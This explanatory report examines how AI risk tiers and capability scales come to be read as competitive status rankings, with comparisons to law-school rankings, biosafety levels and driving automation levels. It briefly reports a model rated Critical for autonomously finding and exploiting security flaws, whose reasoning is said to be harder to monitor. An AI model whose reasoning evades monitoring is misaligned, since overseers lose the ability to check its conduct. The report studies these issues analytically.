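# How AI capability levels and risk tiers come to be read as status rankings

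## What graded AI scales are for and what a status ranking is

A graded scale is a set of numbered or named categories, each with its own definition, for classifying systems, features or safeguards. Artificial intelligence has several. Car engineers use one to state how much of the driving a feature does. Researchers have proposed others to measure how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The companies that build the most powerful models use risk scales, whose categories are called tiers, to grade how dangerous a model's abilities are and determine which protections it needs. Companies publish their tiers, so the readers include customers, investors, journalists and competitors as well as safety staff, and some may take a tier as a sign of who is ahead.

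On 1 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its model Astra had met the tier called Critical for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One sentence of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the "first model we are designating at this level" and says that it requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The tier is an instruction to apply those safeguards, but it can also be read as a boast that OpenAI got there first.

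"First" in that sentence compares Astra with OpenAI's own earlier models. Readers have to add the comparison with rivals that makes it a boast, though OpenAI's wording makes this easy to do. Two days later the company released the model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and the company's first to reach Critical.

### The main scales

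The driving scale is the oldest of the six in the table below. The engineering society SAE International first issued the standard in 2014. The 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels, from no automation to full automation. The level applies to the feature the driver has engaged, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip.

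Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023 and modelled them on laboratory biosafety levels. As Anthropic used the term in 2025, an ASL refers to a set of protections, called a safeguards standard. ASL-2 includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defending the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 requires defences that can withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The stricter standard takes effect when a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it has a specified ability or that nobody can show it lacks that ability. "An ASL-3 model" is therefore loose shorthand for a model running under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the parent policy up to May 2026, including a comprehensive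 rewrite that February.

OpenAI's counterpart dates from 18 December 2023, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, 2023). The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the document.

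Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. It adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) counts five critical levels and two tracked levels in the current edition.

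Two further scales concern general ability. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", grades a system by comparing its performance with that of skilled adults. OpenAI has used a five-level scale that runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. This scale became public through press reports in July 2024. According to Axios' summary of those reports, *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, leaders told staff that the company's systems were at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2.

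| Scale | Author and year | What it grades | Grades | Who assigns the grade | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving automation levels | SAE International, 2014, revised 2021 | The engaged driving feature | Six (0–5) | In practice the manufacturer, from the feature's design | A division of roles between driver and system |
| AI Safety Levels | Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards around a model (as of 2025) | No fixed top; ASL-2 and ASL-3 in use in 2025 | Anthropic | Set protections against misuse and theft |
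| Preparedness thresholds | OpenAI, 2023, version 2 in 2025 | A model's ability in one risk area | Two (High, Critical) in each of three areas | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Critical Capability Levels | Google, 2024, version 3.1 in 2026 | A model's ability in one risk area | Five, plus two tracked levels | Google's internal governance bodies | Risk review, mitigations and, for most levels, a recommended security level |
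| Levels of AGI | Morris and colleagues, 2023 | A system's performance, narrow or general | Six (0–5) | Nobody officially; the authors placed examples themselves | Nothing automatic |
| Five stages | OpenAI, 2024, as Axios relates | The company's systems taken together | Five | OpenAI's leaders | Nothing reported |

The last column is the most relevant to prestige. When a model reaches a tier that triggers safeguards, its developer spends money and loses time. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections, and Constantin put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Announcing a higher AGI level doesn't require a company to spend anything afterwards, so a company that wanted only prestige from a scale would spend less by choosing one without obligations.

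The fifth column also matters because the AI companies grade their own models against thresholds they wrote. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston policy institute, noted that OpenAI set the Critical threshold on its own scale and did its own assessment of Astra, and that outsiders cannot currently tell whether the threshold matches any other developer's. The "Critical" rating therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic or Google, which use different scales.

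### What a number on a category measures

The psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales into four types in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales* explains that he wanted to help social scientists measure things they cannot simply count. One way to tell the types apart is by how much someone could change the numbers without destroying the information in them.

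On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names. Football shirts are the usual example, because a club could swap all the numbers, one for one, and still tell its players apart. An ordinal scale adds order. Answers to a survey question might run from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5), and any relabelling that keeps the sequence, such as 1, 2, 10, 50 and 51, would work as well. The University of Debrecen's *Measurement* compares the types of scale and notes that neither the distances between grades nor their ratios mean anything on an ordinal scale.

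On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences do carry meaning. The step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, and the permitted conversions have the form y = ax + b, with a greater than zero. But 20° is not twice as warm as 10°. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°, and 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and allows only conversions of the form y = ax. A four-metre plank is therefore twice as long as a two-metre plank in feet as well. The table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* pairs each type of data with the statistics Stevens thought proper to it: the most common value for nominal data, the median for ordinal data, and the ordinary average only for interval and ratio data.

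Statisticians have disputed this scheme since he proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it as a rulebook for data analysis. This report does not need to settle that dispute. For AI scales, it is enough that numbering a category does not give it the properties of a number.

The Levels of AGI scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks systems without measuring the distance between levels. Level 2 begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 at the 90th, and Level 4 at the 99th, while Level 5 requires a system to outperform everyone. The steps between these levels cover 40 percentile points, then nine, then about one, and even percentile points are not equal units of skill. Level 4 therefore cannot mean twice the skill of Level 2, and if a company goes from Level 2 to Level 3 in a year, that is no evidence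 of how long it will take to reach Level 4.

OpenAI's tiers are ordinal too, but only within one risk area. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical covers abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent. Nothing in the definitions ranks High in biology above or below High in cybersecurity. All five of Google's Critical Capability Levels are labeled "level 1", but none has a level 2, so each works as a yes-or-no threshold and the number doesn't indicate a rank.

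Numbered categories invite ranking partly because people learn the order of numbers long before they meet any of these definitions. A reader who has never opened Anthropic's policy still knows that 3 comes after 2. The numeral also suggests equal steps, and it doesn't specify what increases from one level to the next. A higher driving level means that software does more of the driving, a higher ASL means stricter protection, and a higher OpenAI tier means a more dangerous ability. An ordinal scale puts things in order, but whether higher is better depends on what the scale is for. A scale of mineral hardness, for example, doesn't rank minerals by quality. Readers supply the value judgment themselves, and in a field that prizes capability they easily take "higher" to mean "better".

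### Technical reading, status reading and status ranking

In technical terms, a tier means only what its definition says, such as which safeguards now apply. People who read it as a status ranking treat it as evidence of how a model or company compares with its rivals. Status here means standing in the eyes of others relative to those rivals, so a distinction that every competitor holds no longer sets any of them apart.

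A status ranking is a public ordering of competitors in which one's rise is another's relative loss. If four companies hold places one to four without ties, one can move up only if another moves down. Tiers don't have this constraint. All four companies could put their models under equally strict protections, or none could, and how safe each company was would depend only on its own safeguards.

A rough test of whether people read a company's tier as a status ranking is whether the tier would lose some of its value for them if a rival reached it too. If they read it as a technical measure, the rival's result would not change what it means.

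Rivals can matter to a technical reading too, so the test needs one correction. When Google decides whether a release poses an acceptable risk, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their makers protect them. If an equally capable model with weak protections is already on the market, one more release may add little danger. The purpose of this comparison with competitors is to estimate harm. Morris and colleagues explicitly offered their levels as a common language for comparing models and measuring progress, so comparing two systems on that scale uses it as intended. A comparison becomes a status reading when someone treats the result as a credit to one company and a defeat for another.

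### The rival explanation

A company may publish a tier for reasons that have nothing to do with prestige, such as its own policy, the law or prudence. Any claim that tiers work as status signals has to explain the evidence better than these simpler reasons do.

Policy is the easiest part to document. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier model release, and it named six earlier releases for which it had done so. After that promise, keeping quiet about Astra would have drawn more suspicion than announcing its tier. The practice extends beyond OpenAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies.

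Companies have since come under legal pressure as well. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, but the company says its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Legal duty can therefore explain some of what a company discloses, but not where it places the news or which adjectives it uses.

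A status reading fits worst when a company applies a tier as a precaution, because it cannot rule out that the model needs it. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 standard although it had not yet determined that the model required it. Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model to be below the threshold. The ASL-3 label was therefore not a finding that the model had reached a new level of ability.

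The two explanations predict different conduct. If disclosure is routine, one would expect a company to publish unwelcome findings alongside flattering ones, keep to the wording of its own definitions and lower a tier as openly as it raised it. OpenAI did the first of these with Astra, reporting in its safety overview that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The Michael Dukakis Institute, while criticising self-assessment, credited the company with disclosing "facts against its own interest". If status is a motive, one would expect a company to compare itself with named competitors, emphasise "first" and "most capable", and claim grades that the scale does not contain.

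A company can publish a tier purely out of duty, and people can still read it as a status ranking. Company documents are evidence of the company's motive, but finding out how people read a tier means studying the people who read it.

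## What the sociology of classification predicts

Sociologists have long studied how people read categories, mostly in fields far from AI, such as wine, nursing and legal education. Their findings give good reason to expect that readers will turn some AI tiers into ranks. The findings also show that turning a category into a rank takes several steps, and AI companies' published tiers supply only some of them.

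### From kinds to ranks

In *Ordinalization* (2016), the sociologist Marion Fourcade separates three ways of judging things. A nominal judgment sorts them into kinds, a cardinal judgment counts them, and an ordinal judgment places them above or below one another. The terms resemble Stevens's types of scale, which he used to work out what arithmetic a set of numbers allows, but Fourcade is interested in how classifying affects the people and things classified.

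French wine regions come close to a purely nominal classification, in which categories differ but none ranks above another. According to Barnard and Fourcade's *Das Unbehagen an der Ordinalisierung* (2021), a winegrower in Vosne-Romanée will insist that nobody can compare the local red with the one from Morey-St-Denis, although the villages are a few kilometres apart and both wines are made only from Pinot Noir.

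Different kinds rarely stay unranked, because somebody usually needs to compare them. For the census of 1800, the French state asked each département for population figures and received long written descriptions instead. Officials could not add these up or use them to compare one département's economy with another's. An ordinal judgment needs a common metric, a property that every item has to a greater or lesser degree. Once someone provides one, people can treat differences between items as making some better than others.

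Ranking also has a political appeal, because it seems to hold everyone to the same criteria and let anyone climb. Barnard and Fourcade give the example of the American IQ test, which early on replaced experts' opinions because people thought it more neutral and democratic. The test also put many traits on one scale, which made whole populations easy to compare, and people used the comparisons to defend the existing ethnic hierarchy as natural.

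*Categories All the Way Down* (Fourcade and Healy, 2017) argues that people use scores to create kinds and then use the kinds to create new scores. AI risk tiers are well suited to this. Evaluators score a model, and the company decides whether the results put it at High. High is a kind, so a model is either in it or out of it. A reader who then counts how many Highs each company has reached has created a new score, which no framework defines.

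Categories also direct attention. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications of diseases, of races under apartheid and of nurses' work, and found that each made some things visible and hid others. Nursing researchers in Iowa listed what nurses do so that hospital records would show previously unrecorded work, such as giving emotional support. Hospitals could then credit nurses for this work, but they could also monitor it more closely, and work left off the list became harder to defend.

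A reader of OpenAI's tiers likewise learns that a model is High in cybersecurity, but not whether it barely reached the threshold or went far past it, or how well its safeguards work. Two models with the same label can look equal even when one is much more dangerous.

### What rankings did to law schools

The most detailed evidence of how organisations respond to public ranking comes from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked every year since 1990. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined the consequences from inside the schools. Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Espeland and Sauder conducted 135 in-depth interviews with deans, careers directors, professors and others from more than 50 law schools, according to Sauder and Lancaster's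 *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006).

One of the two mechanisms Espeland and Sauder describe is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people's reactions to a rank help make it true. If good applicants avoid a school because its rank has fallen, its next class will have weaker test scores. Test scores count towards the ranking, so the school may fall again.

The other mechanism is commensuration, turning different qualities into one common measure so that people can compare them. Sauder and Lancaster describe how the magazine did this. Reputation made up 40 per cent of a law school's total, selectivity 25, graduates' employment 20 and faculty resources 15. The magazine then set the top school's total to 100 and expressed every other total as a percentage of it. If Yale came top with 22 points and the University of Alabama had 10.4, Alabama's score was 47.3. The magazine chose the weights, and different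 weights would have produced a different order.

Espeland and Sauder found that law schools responded to rankings mainly by moving resources, redefining staff members' work and gaming the figures. Deans said they spent more on marketing and gave scholarships for high test scores that they had once given for financial need. Careers offices shifted from counselling students to maximising employment figures. Sauder and Lancaster relay a list of gaming tactics from the acting president of the law schools' association. Some schools encouraged weak candidates to apply so that they could reject more people and look more selective, and some temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates.

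Two older principles predict this. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued around the same time that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it is supposed to monitor. Both principles explain why the employment rate stopped being good evidence of graduates' prospects, and Campbell's also explains why the careers office stopped giving advice.

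Sauder and Lancaster used admissions data for 1996–2003 to test whether applicants responded to small changes in rank, since interviews had shown only what administrators believed. At the time, the magazine numbered only the top 50 schools and listed the rest alphabetically within three broad groups. Comparing each school with itself over time, they found that a numbered school received nearly 19 more applications for each place it gained. Each place also raised the share of applicants with top test scores by 0.13 percentage points. The number of applications did not differ significantly among the three broad groups.

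They also found the feedback loop that deans feared, but their figures imply that it is weak. When the share of top scorers among a school's applicants rose by one percentage point, the school's later rank improved by about half a place. A school that rose ten places would gain 1.3 percentage points of top scorers, which would improve its later rank by about 0.6 of a place. Other causes would have to sustain most of the ten-place rise.

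Later research finds that rankings influence students even less. Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan, in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, compared changes in schools' ranks with changes in students' preferences a year later. For example, they compared rank changes between 2014 and 2015 with preference changes between 2015 and 2016, as Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024) explains. The correlation was very weakly positive at best and often weakly negative. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) discusses an analysis of applications from 1989 to 2017 and concludes that rankings matter to students mainly at the very top, at Harvard, Stanford and Yale. William Henderson and Andrew Morriss, in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, likewise found that students paid extra for elite schools but gave up rank elsewhere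 for lower tuition.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different years and measure different things, and even the effects that Sauder and Lancaster found were modest. Henderson and Morriss still describe competition among schools as a positional arms race. In 2003, 178 of 186 deans signed a letter warning applicants about the rankings, yet their schools kept competing for rank. "I don't think you can just ignore them," one dean said. Schools reacted to how much they thought applicants cared about the rankings, and they may have overestimated this. An AI company could make the same mistake and compete over tiers that its customers barely notice, so a company's conduct is poor evidence of how readers interpret the tiers.

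The weak results for the magazine's broad groups also matter for AI, because High and Critical are closer to those groups than to a numbered list. In a typical year about 68 per cent of the numbered schools changed rank, while 82 per cent of all schools stayed in the same group, so the numbered list produced far more news. Broad groups could still harm a school. The magazine called its groups tiers, and after a school fell from the second to the third, one administrator described students asking why they should come to a third-tier school.

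### How publication turns a comparison into a contest

In *How rankings produce competition*, Brankovic, Ringel and Werron (2018) study global university rankings and describe four operations that a ranking combines: comparing performances, quantifying them, presenting them visually and publishing the results repeatedly. They argue that together these operations make a reputation for excellence scarce and turn a stable status order into continuing competition.

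Rankings create artificial scarcity, because universities can all produce more research but only one can come first in a ranked table. Werron and Ringel, in *Rankings*, therefore define the comparison in a ranking as zero-sum, meaning people can credit a quality to one competitor only by denying it to the others. They add that such comparisons don't need numbers. Calling someone the greatest composer of all time, for example, denies that status to every other composer.

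*Have you ever thought about rankings as a social phenomenon* (2021), an On Think Tanks essay by a member of the Bielefeld group, argues that regular publication puts organisations on a schedule that never lets them stop competing. It also claims that rankings create the race rather than speed it up. That is too strong for law schools, which had reputations to defend before 1990, but each annual edition does give them another chance to win or lose.

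AI risk tiers meet these four conditions unevenly. They come closest on repeated publication, since OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, though that ties the timing to the company's own schedule and no outside publisher sets a common date. The tiers are only partly quantified. Anthropic numbers its ASLs, while OpenAI uses the words High and Critical, and neither company gives a model an overall score. For visual presentation, a company can show its own models and risk areas in a table, but the table doesn't include competitors.

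Tiers fall furthest short on comparison, because staff compare a model with a threshold that any number of companies can reach. The theory therefore predicts that publishing tiers will not by itself produce a status ranking. Someone has to make the comparison zero-sum, perhaps a journalist who ranks several companies or a company that declares itself first.

Business software vendors put a lot of effort into improving their position once somebody ranks them. *Managing the Metrics*, a book chapter based on fieldwork among technology vendors, describes their response to the Magic Quadrant, a chart on which the research firm Gartner sorts 20 to 25 vendors into leaders, challengers, visionaries and niche players. Many buyers choose their shortlists solely from this chart. Vendors employ specialists to cultivate Gartner's analysts. They try to overtake particular rivals or weaken a rival's position,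 and some lobby for new market categories, where the top place is still empty.

### Two models and no winner

Suppose a company rates model A High only in biology and model B High only in cybersecurity, on the same scale. Both models need safeguards, but of different kinds. A is rated higher in biology and B is rated higher in cybersecurity, so neither outranks the other overall.

An analyst can rank the two models by reducing each profile to one number. If biology has weight *w* and cybersecurity has weight 1 − *w*, A scores *w* and B scores 1 − *w*. A ranks higher whenever *w* is greater than one half. OpenAI's definitions don't give a value for *w*, so the ranking depends entirely on the analyst's choice. Counting High ratings produces a tie, because each model has one.

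Werron and Ringel describe an early case of separate scores being turned into a ranking. In 1708 the French critic Roger de Piles graded painters from 0 to 20 on composition, drawing, colour and expression, but he did not calculate overall scores or order the painters by merit. Other critics copied the format for poets and musicians. In 1810, about a century later, Jean-François Sobry published the first version that totalled the scores and ordered the table by them.

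Companies can be ranked by who reached a level first without weighting the risk areas. If A's maker announced its High in March and B's maker in June, A's maker was first to High. The dates give a clear order, but they don't show which model is more dangerous or better protected. B's maker can reply that it was first to High in cybersecurity, so each additional risk area gives companies another chance to be first.

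Some comparisons between profiles are legitimate. A model C that is High in both areas, with the profile (1, 1), outranks A and B whatever the weights, because it matches each of them in one area and has more dangerous abilities in the other. In the ordinary technical sense, this ranking means that C needs more protections. The comparison only works if all three companies apply the same thresholds, which in practice they don't.

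### Signs of a status reading

No study lists the signs that people are reading an AI tier as a mark of status. The checklist below is this report's own, based on the research above. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so it counts for little unless the evidence makes that explanation less likely.

| Sign | Why status would produce it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "First" language | Only one company can be first, so the word makes the comparison zero-sum | The company means the first of its own models, or wants to mark when new safeguards begin |
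| The tier named without its safeguards | A bare label is easier to compare than a label with its conditions | A headline or chart has little room |
| Announcement before determination | The label is attractive before anyone has shown that the model meets the definition | The company cannot rule the tier out and applies it as a precaution |
| The label moved from a threshold to a product or company | A finding about one ability becomes a judgment of overall worth | Writers use convenient shorthand |
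| Unofficial intermediate grades | Competitors within a broad category want to stand out from each other | The official grades miss a practical difference |
| Definitions under competitive pressure | Companies reshape the criteria on which others compare them | New evidence changes the estimate of risk |

Announcing a tier before determining whether the model requires it is the weakest sign on its own. A careful company will repeatedly assign tiers as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and a reader who checks only the dates can't distinguish it from a boastful one. The sign becomes useful when the company, or someone reporting on it, omits the uncertainty and presents the tier as an achievement.

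Unofficial intermediate grades, such as Level 2+ for cars and BSL-3+ for laboratories, also need careful interpretation, because people may add them for practical reasons. Barnard and Fourcade describe parents in the 1950s who used intelligence scales to argue for a category of learning disability between "normal" and "mentally handicapped". The lower label usually sent a child to an institution, while the new one let parents argue for an ordinary school with extra support. They wanted that placement, and prestige had little to do with it. People have reason to add a grade wherever crossing an official line has large consequences, as it does for every tier that triggers expensive safeguards.

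"First" language is stronger evidence when it names or clearly implies rivals, because a company can fully report a tier without comparing itself to them. Changes to definitions can be stronger evidence still, because they affect what a company has to do. But when a change follows a rival's release, the company may want to keep up, or it may have concluded that its own release adds less danger now that a similar model is available. Its stated reasons, and whether it keeps other protections in place, help show which explanation is right.

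The signs also come from different people. A company controls its announcements and its framework, but journalists, customers and competitors can shorten a label or add a plus to it on their own. If only outsiders do these things, they are reading the tier as status, even though the company may have published it for routine reasons.

### Where the analogy with law schools fails

Ringel, Brankovic and Werron (2020), in *The Organizational Engine of Rankings*, argue that researchers have explained the spread of rankings through broad forces, such as trust in numbers, and have overlooked the organisations that produce them. AI companies mostly assign tiers to their own models, on scales that do not match, whereas an outsider ranks law schools on a single list, whether or not the schools cooperate.

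Self-grading makes a status ranking harder to establish, because no list ranks the companies against each other. It also makes favourable results easier to arrange, because an AI company can rewrite its thresholds, while a law school that disliked the magazine's weights could only complain or adapt. The software vendors are a closer parallel, since they try to influence Gartner's categories as well as their places in them, though they need Gartner to agree to any change.

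Another difference is that a law school always wants a better rank, while an AI company may prefer a lower tier because a higher one brings safeguards and delay. Goodhart's law applies in either case, but an AI company could distort its results in either direction. If it wanted prestige, it would favour tests that display its model's abilities and would be quick to declare a threshold met. If it wanted to avoid safeguards and delay, it would favour tests that its model fails, or define the threshold so narrowly that no model would soon reach it. Only upward pressure on tiers supports the status explanation, and evidence of companies playing down their tiers would count against it.

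### Costly signals

Economists have another explanation for why a company would publicise a tier. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence considered employers who cannot see how able an applicant is. A degree can signal ability to them, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete than others do.

The same reasoning can apply to a company that wants customers and regulators to believe it is careful. Let *B* be the value of being believed. Let *c* be the cost of meeting a tier's safeguards for a careful company, which already has most of them, and *d* the cost for a careless one, which would have to build them from nothing. Meeting the standard distinguishes the two when *c* < *B* < *d*. If *B* is 10, *c* is 6 and *d* is 15, the careful company gains 4 by meeting the standard and the careless one would lose 5. Only the careful company meets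 it, so outsiders can correctly infer that the company is careful even though it is acting in its own interest.

The label no longer distinguishes the two companies if outsiders cannot check the safeguards, because a careless company could then announce the tier without doing the work. If the announcement alone costs 1, both companies will make it. Outsiders can observe delays fairly easily, as when OpenAI held back Astra, but it is much harder for them to judge how strong the protections are.

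A risk tier can also make a company look careful, because of the safeguards, and its model look powerful, because of the finding that triggered them. Customers may care more about the model's power. Announcing a tier can therefore serve a company's interest in prestige even when the announcement is accurate, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

Signalling and status lead to different expectations about rivals. In Spence's model, a second careful company that meets the same standard does not weaken what the first has shown about itself, but if the tier is a mark of status, the second company's arrival makes it less valuable. Sauder and Lancaster, drawing on the economic sociologist Joel Podolny, also note that signals can stop reflecting the quality they are supposed to represent and still influence behaviour. For this reason, it is a useful sign when a company names the tier without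 its safeguards. A company trying to prove that it is careful has every reason to describe the safeguards, because a careless rival would find them expensive to copy.

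## Observed use of two older scales: biosafety levels and driving automation levels

The public has used biosafety levels for laboratories and automation levels for cars long enough to show what happens when people outside the committee that defined a scale start using it. An institute has to build a laboratory to its level, at great expense, and an outside body may inspect the result, whereas a carmaker assigns the level of its own driving feature, a difference that matters for AI tiers.

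### What biosafety levels grade

Most countries give a laboratory that handles disease-causing organisms a biosafety level (BSL) from 1 to 4, a format Anthropic later borrowed for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The number describes containment, or how well the building, equipment and working rules keep organisms away from staff and everyone outside.

BSL-1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Staff work at open benches and take basic precautions, such as washing their hands. BSL-2 is for microbes that can cause disease but don't usually spread through the air. The laboratory restricts entry, and staff wear protective clothing and use a ventilated cabinet for any step that might release droplets.

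Peters (2018) explains in *The global proliferation of high-containment biological laboratories* that BSL-3 laboratories handle potentially lethal organisms that infect people who inhale them. Air flows into these laboratories so that it doesn't carry organisms out. BSL-4 laboratories handle agents that are often fatal, spread through the air or in some unknown way, and generally have no vaccine or treatment. They filter their air and treat their water and waste, and researchers change clothes and shower on the way in and out. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) has equipment data for 49 BSL-4 laboratories. Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply in 41 of them, work through sealed cabinets in seven, and use both in one.

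The organism and the work done with it determine the biosafety level, so the level doesn't measure the quality of the science. The virus behind the 2003 SARS epidemic doesn't require BSL-4, the highest level, so a team could make important discoveries about it in a lower-level laboratory. Moving a harmless yeast into a BSL-4 suite would make a team's work less convenient with no benefit to the research.

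### The highest level as a status symbol

In February 2017 a laboratory in Wuhan was about to become the first on the Chinese mainland with permission to work at BSL-4. Scientific American's *China to Permit Lab Poised to Study World's Most Dangerous Pathogens* quoted Tim Trevan, the founder of an American biosafety consultancy, who thought China might mainly be trying to prove that it was competitive. "It is a big status symbol in biology," he said, "whether it's a need or not." The article itself described Chinese microbiologists as celebrating their entrance to an "elite cadre".

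Trevan plainly named status as a motive, but his remark is one consultant's opinion about one country. In the same article, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, suspected that China's plan for five to seven BSL-4 laboratories by 2025 was a reaction to the networks in the United States and Europe, which he also considered unwarranted. Such a reaction could reflect competition for prestige, but fear would explain it equally well, because work on dangerous pathogens can serve both defence and attack, and Ebright expected other governments to suspect that the spare capacity was for weapons.

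The number of BSL-4 laboratories has grown. Peters cites the US Government Accountability Office, which counted five in the United States before the attacks of September 2001 and 15 by 2007, including at least one still being planned. Worldwide, King's College London counted 59 in 23 countries in 2021 and 69 in 27 countries at the start of 2023. Of those 69, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned, so part of the growth consists of laboratories that had only been announced.

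These counts are also imprecise. Around 2007 and 2008, four American lists gave national totals of 5, 11, 12 and 15. Some included unfinished laboratories, but Peters could not explain why the same government office had reported 15 one year and 5 the next.

Either competition for prestige or a series of epidemics could explain the growing number of BSL-4 laboratories. King's College London dates the steady growth from the anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003. After COVID-19 began, nine countries announced 12 more BSL-4 laboratories, and five of those countries had never had one.

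The Wuhan BSL-4 laboratory also had public health reasons behind it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences approved the project in 2003, and SARS gave it momentum. Its director, Yuan Zhiming, said that about a million Chinese people worked in Africa and that the country had to be ready for viruses such as Ebola. He planned for the laboratory to study emerging diseases, store viruses and serve as a reference laboratory for the World Health Organization. Its first project, however, was on a virus that needs only BSL-3. Someone could read this as a sign that the laboratory was built for prestige, but starting with a less dangerous organism is also a sensible way to bring a new laboratory into use.

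Peters adds money as a motive for building BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories, since biotechnology brings substantial income to some of the states that have them. All 47 developed and emerging economies in one financial index have such laboratories, and most states that can afford them seem to build them. Peters also warns that a government may have reasons for building them beyond those it states.

Data on the laboratories' ownership and size slightly favour the health explanation. Of 66 BSL-4 laboratories with a known owner, 41 are government public-health institutions and 13 are mainly for defence. Nearly half of the laboratories with a known size cover less than 200 square metres, about the area of a singles tennis court. A government seeking prestige would presumably build something larger, although a small laboratory can receive the same BSL-4 designation as a large one.

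In some places the BSL-4 label is a burden. Japan built its first BSL-4 laboratory in 1981, but safety concerns restricted it to lower-risk pathogens until 2015. Any prestige it brought Japan abroad was not enough to get it approved for BSL-4 work sooner.

Even if Trevan was right about China, the Wuhan laboratory's label still indicated BSL-4 containment. The laboratory cost 300 million yuan, or about US$44 million, and the national accreditation service examined its infrastructure, equipment and management before certifying it. Because of this inspection, even a government that wants a BSL-4 laboratory purely for show has to pay for the containment, which makes the label expensive to fake, as Spence's model of signalling requires.

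### BSL-3+, a grade without a definition

King's College London also found 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL-3+" or "BSL-3 enhanced". They take extra precautions for work that is riskier than usual but doesn't necessarily call for BSL-4, most often on dangerous strains of bird flu. Scientists have used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to make pathogens more transmissible or more virulent.

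International guidelines define biosafety levels 1 to 4, but none defines the "plus" in BSL-3+. Few countries give any guidance on it, and the documents that recommend BSL-3+ differ on what it requires. One laboratory might filter its exhaust air and require staff to shower before leaving, while another might add training and a stricter emergency plan. King's College London found little or no research showing that these additions make the riskier work safe enough.

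Practical need explains the BSL-3+ grade better than prestige does. Staff who work with bird flu have good reason to want more protection than BSL-3 gives them, and they need a name for it. The grade can still mislead because it is undefined, so outsiders who see the plus know that something was added but can't tell what.

The official boundary between BSL-3+ and BSL-4 may also matter. States that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention declare their BSL-4 laboratories to one another as a confidence-building measure, but they have no such duty for BSL-3+. A laboratory that stays at BSL-3+ therefore avoids a declaration as well as the cost of BSL-4. Nobody has shown that laboratories choose BSL-3+ for this reason. King's College London wants the World Health Organization to write criteria for BSL-3+, which would at least let outsiders compare one such laboratory with another.

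### Six ways to divide the driving

SAE International took most of its driving scale from one that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013 in a study of the legal consequences of automation. The German scale had no level for a car that can drive itself anywhere. SAE International added one, Level 5.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something fails |
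|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | The person, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, on any road a person could manage | System | System |

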